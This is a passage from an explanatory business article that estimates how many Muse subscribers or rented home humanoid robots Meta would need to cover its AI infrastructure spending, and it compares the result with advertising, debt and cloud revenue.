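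That relief is temporary, because Meta will buy more equipment next year. If it spent $140 billion every year, the yearly charges would grow to $140 billion in the sixth year, and Meta would again need 583 million subscribers. Meta (2026) expects most of the growth in its 2026 expenses to come from infrastructure, including higher depreciation and the cost of renting other companies' cloud services. Rented capacity is an extra cost that the table leaves out because it isn't capital expenditure.

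But subscribers would not have to pay for everything Meta builds, because Meta also uses the same data centers to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Li said in October that Meta had begun using Muse models to analyse content for its apps and advertising, and that in tests the models cost over 80% less per unit of work than the older systems, EconoTimes reported. Meta does not disclose how much of its capital spending goes to personal agents. If the share were a quarter, the $20 plan would need 146 million subscribers.

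The cost of running the AI pushes the number of subscribers needed back up. *'The math doesn't work'* (Caswell, 2026) describes an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that heavy users of ChatGPT and Claude get far more computing than their subscriptions pay for. A $200 plan could give such a user thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Light users offset some of this cost because they hardly use the plans they pay for. The owner of a robot that relied on Meta's servers would probably be a heavy user. If running the AI used up half of each fee, Meta would need twice as many subscribers as the table shows.

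Most of the fee for a rented robot pays for the machine. If a NEO lasted four years, only $82 of its monthly rent would be left after paying for the hardware. At that rate, covering $140 billion would take about 142 million robots rather than 23 million, even if repairs, remote operators and the AI cost nothing. If each robot lasted five years, it would take about 70 million.

Someone would also have to pay for the robots before any rent came in. At $20,000 each, 1X's retail price, 23 million of them would cost about $467 billion, more than three times Meta's capital expenditure for 2026. Meta could build them for less, especially at that scale, but even at $6,000 each they would cost about as much as a year of its spending on AI infrastructure. Selling the robots outright would move that cost to the buyers, but it would leave Meta with only a software fee, probably much closer to $20 or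 $100 than to $499.

### How many people pay for AI now

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in Muse's first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Zuckerberg said about a quarter of them used their agent on a given day. Meta has not published how many pay or reported Muse's revenue separately. If all 10 million took the $20-a-month plan, they would pay $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of Meta's capital expenditure.

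The share of ChatGPT users who subscribe gives a better idea of how many Muse users would pay. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, so roughly one user in eighteen was paying. At that rate, Muse's first 10 million users would include about 560,000 subscribers. On the $20-a-month plan, they would bring in about $133 million a year, which is less than Meta spends on infrastructure in nine hours.

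OpenAI has probably gained subscribers since February, and Muse is still new and available in few countries. But even OpenAI's forecast for 2030 is well under half of the 583 million subscribers Meta would need at $20 a month. The Information reported in November 2025 that OpenAI, which had every reason to be optimistic, expected about 220 million people to pay for ChatGPT by then.

Paid assistants for office workers are a smaller market so far. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it had sold 15 million subscriptions to Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Netflix, one of the most successful consumer subscriptions, had about 325 million paying members at the time, after almost two decades of streaming. Meta's apps reach billions of people, an unusually large group to sell to, but most of them have never paid Meta anything.

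### How many homes might have a humanoid

A robot could bring in more per subscriber than a chatbot, because its owner might pay $499 a month rather than $20, but there are still few humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted roughly 7,000 in industrial and professional service use in 2025, according to Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*. Robot vacuum makers shipped tens of millions of machines. If all 10,000 people who ordered a NEO rented one at $499 a month, they would pay about $60 million a year, which is less than Meta spends on capital expenditure in four hours.

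Forecasts for humanoids vary widely and are more cautious about homes than factories. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs predicted that manufacturers would ship 1.4 million humanoids for all uses in 2035. If all of them went to households paying Meta $499 a month, that year's robots would bring in $8.4 billion a year. Morgan Stanley predicted in 2025 that the world would have about a billion humanoids by 2050, with only about 80 million of them in homes.

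Morgan Stanley forecasts 80 million robots in 2050. At $499 a month, Meta could raise $140 billion a year if it kept the whole fee from about three in ten of them. At $100 a month, it would fall short even if it supplied every robot. The servers Meta is buying now will also have been scrapped almost twenty years before 2050.

Both banks earn money by trading technology shares and raising capital for technology companies, so they benefit from enthusiasm about robots. Morgan Stanley also arranged the debt for one of Meta's largest data centers. These interests give it little reason to understate the home market, which makes its low figure for homes somewhat more credible.

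If several households shared a robot, there could be more paying households than robots. Gatsby, a San Francisco company, launched a service in May 2026 that sends a humanoid made by another company to clean an apartment for $150. A robot that visited 20 homes a month would bring in $3,000, six times NEO's rent, before the cost of transport and staff. But customers can stop using such a service at any time, and the cleaning company would choose whose AI to use.

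How fast home robots spread will depend heavily on whether they work. Hart reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 software completed 56% of its tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It made the bed 67% of the time and tidied toys 40% of the time. That is impressive in unfamiliar homes, but few people would pay hundreds of dollars a month for a robot that fails at almost half its chores.

### How Meta pays for AI today

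Advertising pays for most of Meta's AI buildout. The company's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Its operations must therefore have produced about $32.8 billion, or 94% of that quarter's capital expenditure, and almost all of that money came from advertisers.

AI may also already be increasing Meta's advertising revenue. That revenue was about $13 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, because Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each. Over a full year, an increase of that size would equal the fees from 217 million subscribers paying $20 a month. Some of the growth would have happened without better AI, and Meta does not report how much came from AI. But if AI accounted for even a tenth of it, that would be worth more than the fees from 20 million subscribers.

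Borrowing covers a growing share of the rest. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta issued $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter and bought back no shares, after spending more than $10 billion on buybacks a year earlier. Li described a deliberate move towards "a greater mix of debt" for long-lived infrastructure. The gap will probably widen in the fourth quarter, for which Meta's forecast implies capital expenditure of at least $49 billion. Legal costs also draw on Meta's cash. The company took a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter for a settlement over young people's safety, and a New Mexico judge has ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an order it plans to appeal.

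Outside investors also own part of the infrastructure. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of a joint venture to build Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana that will cost about $27 billion. Meta kept 20% and rents the site from the venture. Renting spreads Meta's payments over the years it uses the buildings, but Meta still needs the money to make them.

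Gerut writes that Meta also plans to create a new class of stock and to move money from Reality Labs into AI. The transfer fits poorly with Ulanoff's expectation that robots will bring in money for AI, because it takes money from the division that makes the robot. The cuts to Reality Labs seem to fall mainly on virtual reality, so Max may not lose anything.

### What else Meta plans to sell

Meta has several ways to earn money from AI that don't require a robot. Zuckerberg told investors in July that personal agents would be the basis of Meta's next wave of products and revenue, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)推出AI个人智能体Muse* (2026). Meta also sells developers a coding agent, Muse Code. On 12 October it released Muse Wonder, a more capable model for the Muse agent. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) describes the model as part of a push for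 subscription income.

Meta could also earn fees from businesses. If a shop paid Meta 5% of each sale that Muse arranged, a user who bought $400 of goods a month through the agent would bring Meta $20 a month, as much as a subscriber. Many families spend more than $400 a month on groceries alone.

Cloud computing could be much larger than either. Meta has been preparing to rent computing capacity to other companies, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do. Fortune points to Google, which now gets a quarter of its revenue from sources other than advertising because of its 18-year-old cloud business. If a cloud business brought in a quarter of Meta's present revenue, that would be about $65 billion a year. Meta would need 269 million people on the $20 plan to collect as much.

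A cloud business would also fit the timing of Meta's spending better than a robot would. Other companies want computing capacity now, and Meta could rent out whatever it didn't need as soon as a data center opened. But Google's experience suggests that building a cloud business takes many years, and Meta would have to win customers from three established rivals. It would also have to decide how much capacity to keep for Muse, and eventually for robots.

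### Funding the buildout or justifying it

Robot subscription fees could not fund the AI buildout during the life of the equipment Meta is now buying. Meta would need tens of millions of robots in homes, each bringing in a high fee that was nearly all profit, and it has not yet started selling them. Fees could contribute a small amount later, but so could any profitable product, so this would not explain why Meta chose to build a robot.

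The claim that robots could help *justify* the buildout is more plausible, because investors pay for profits they expect many years ahead. Otto noted before the October results that investors still wanted clarity about how Meta's spending would produce returns. After the results, the shares rose more than 5% as investors focused on revenue growth and the popularity of Meta's new AI tools, even though Meta had reported no revenue from Muse. Signs of adoption can evidently reassure investors before a product makes money.

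That reassurance is worth money because a company whose investors believe in its plans can sell shares at a higher price and borrow at a lower interest rate. At 5% interest, the $24.9 billion that Meta borrowed in the second quarter would cost about $1.2 billion a year, which 5.2 million subscribers to the $20 plan could cover. Meta would still have to repay the loan, but that many subscriptions could reassure lenders, and 5 million is a realistic target for a company of Meta's size.

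A robot could strengthen the case by raising what a household might spend on AI. Two visits a month from Gatsby cost $300, fifteen times the price of Muse's cheaper plan. An investor who doubts that 583 million people will pay for help with email might still believe that some of the money people spend on cleaning and care could go to AI.

Tesla already relies on this kind of belief. Elon Musk wrote in September 2025 that about 80% of Tesla's value would eventually come from Optimus, when the company had sold none to the public. Meta's executives have relied on robots far less, justifying the spending mainly with advertising and personal agents. Neither Gerut nor EconoTimes mentions robots in reporting the October results. Investors already worried about costs could also see a humanoid as another expensive project.

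Ulanoff's opening in TechRadar supports the second version, because it says adoption is needed "to justify" the spending, which adoption would do by showing demand. The headline goes further and says readers will pay for the revolution. That is defensible if it means owners will be asked to contribute, but Meta's own figures contradict the claim that their fees will cover the cost.
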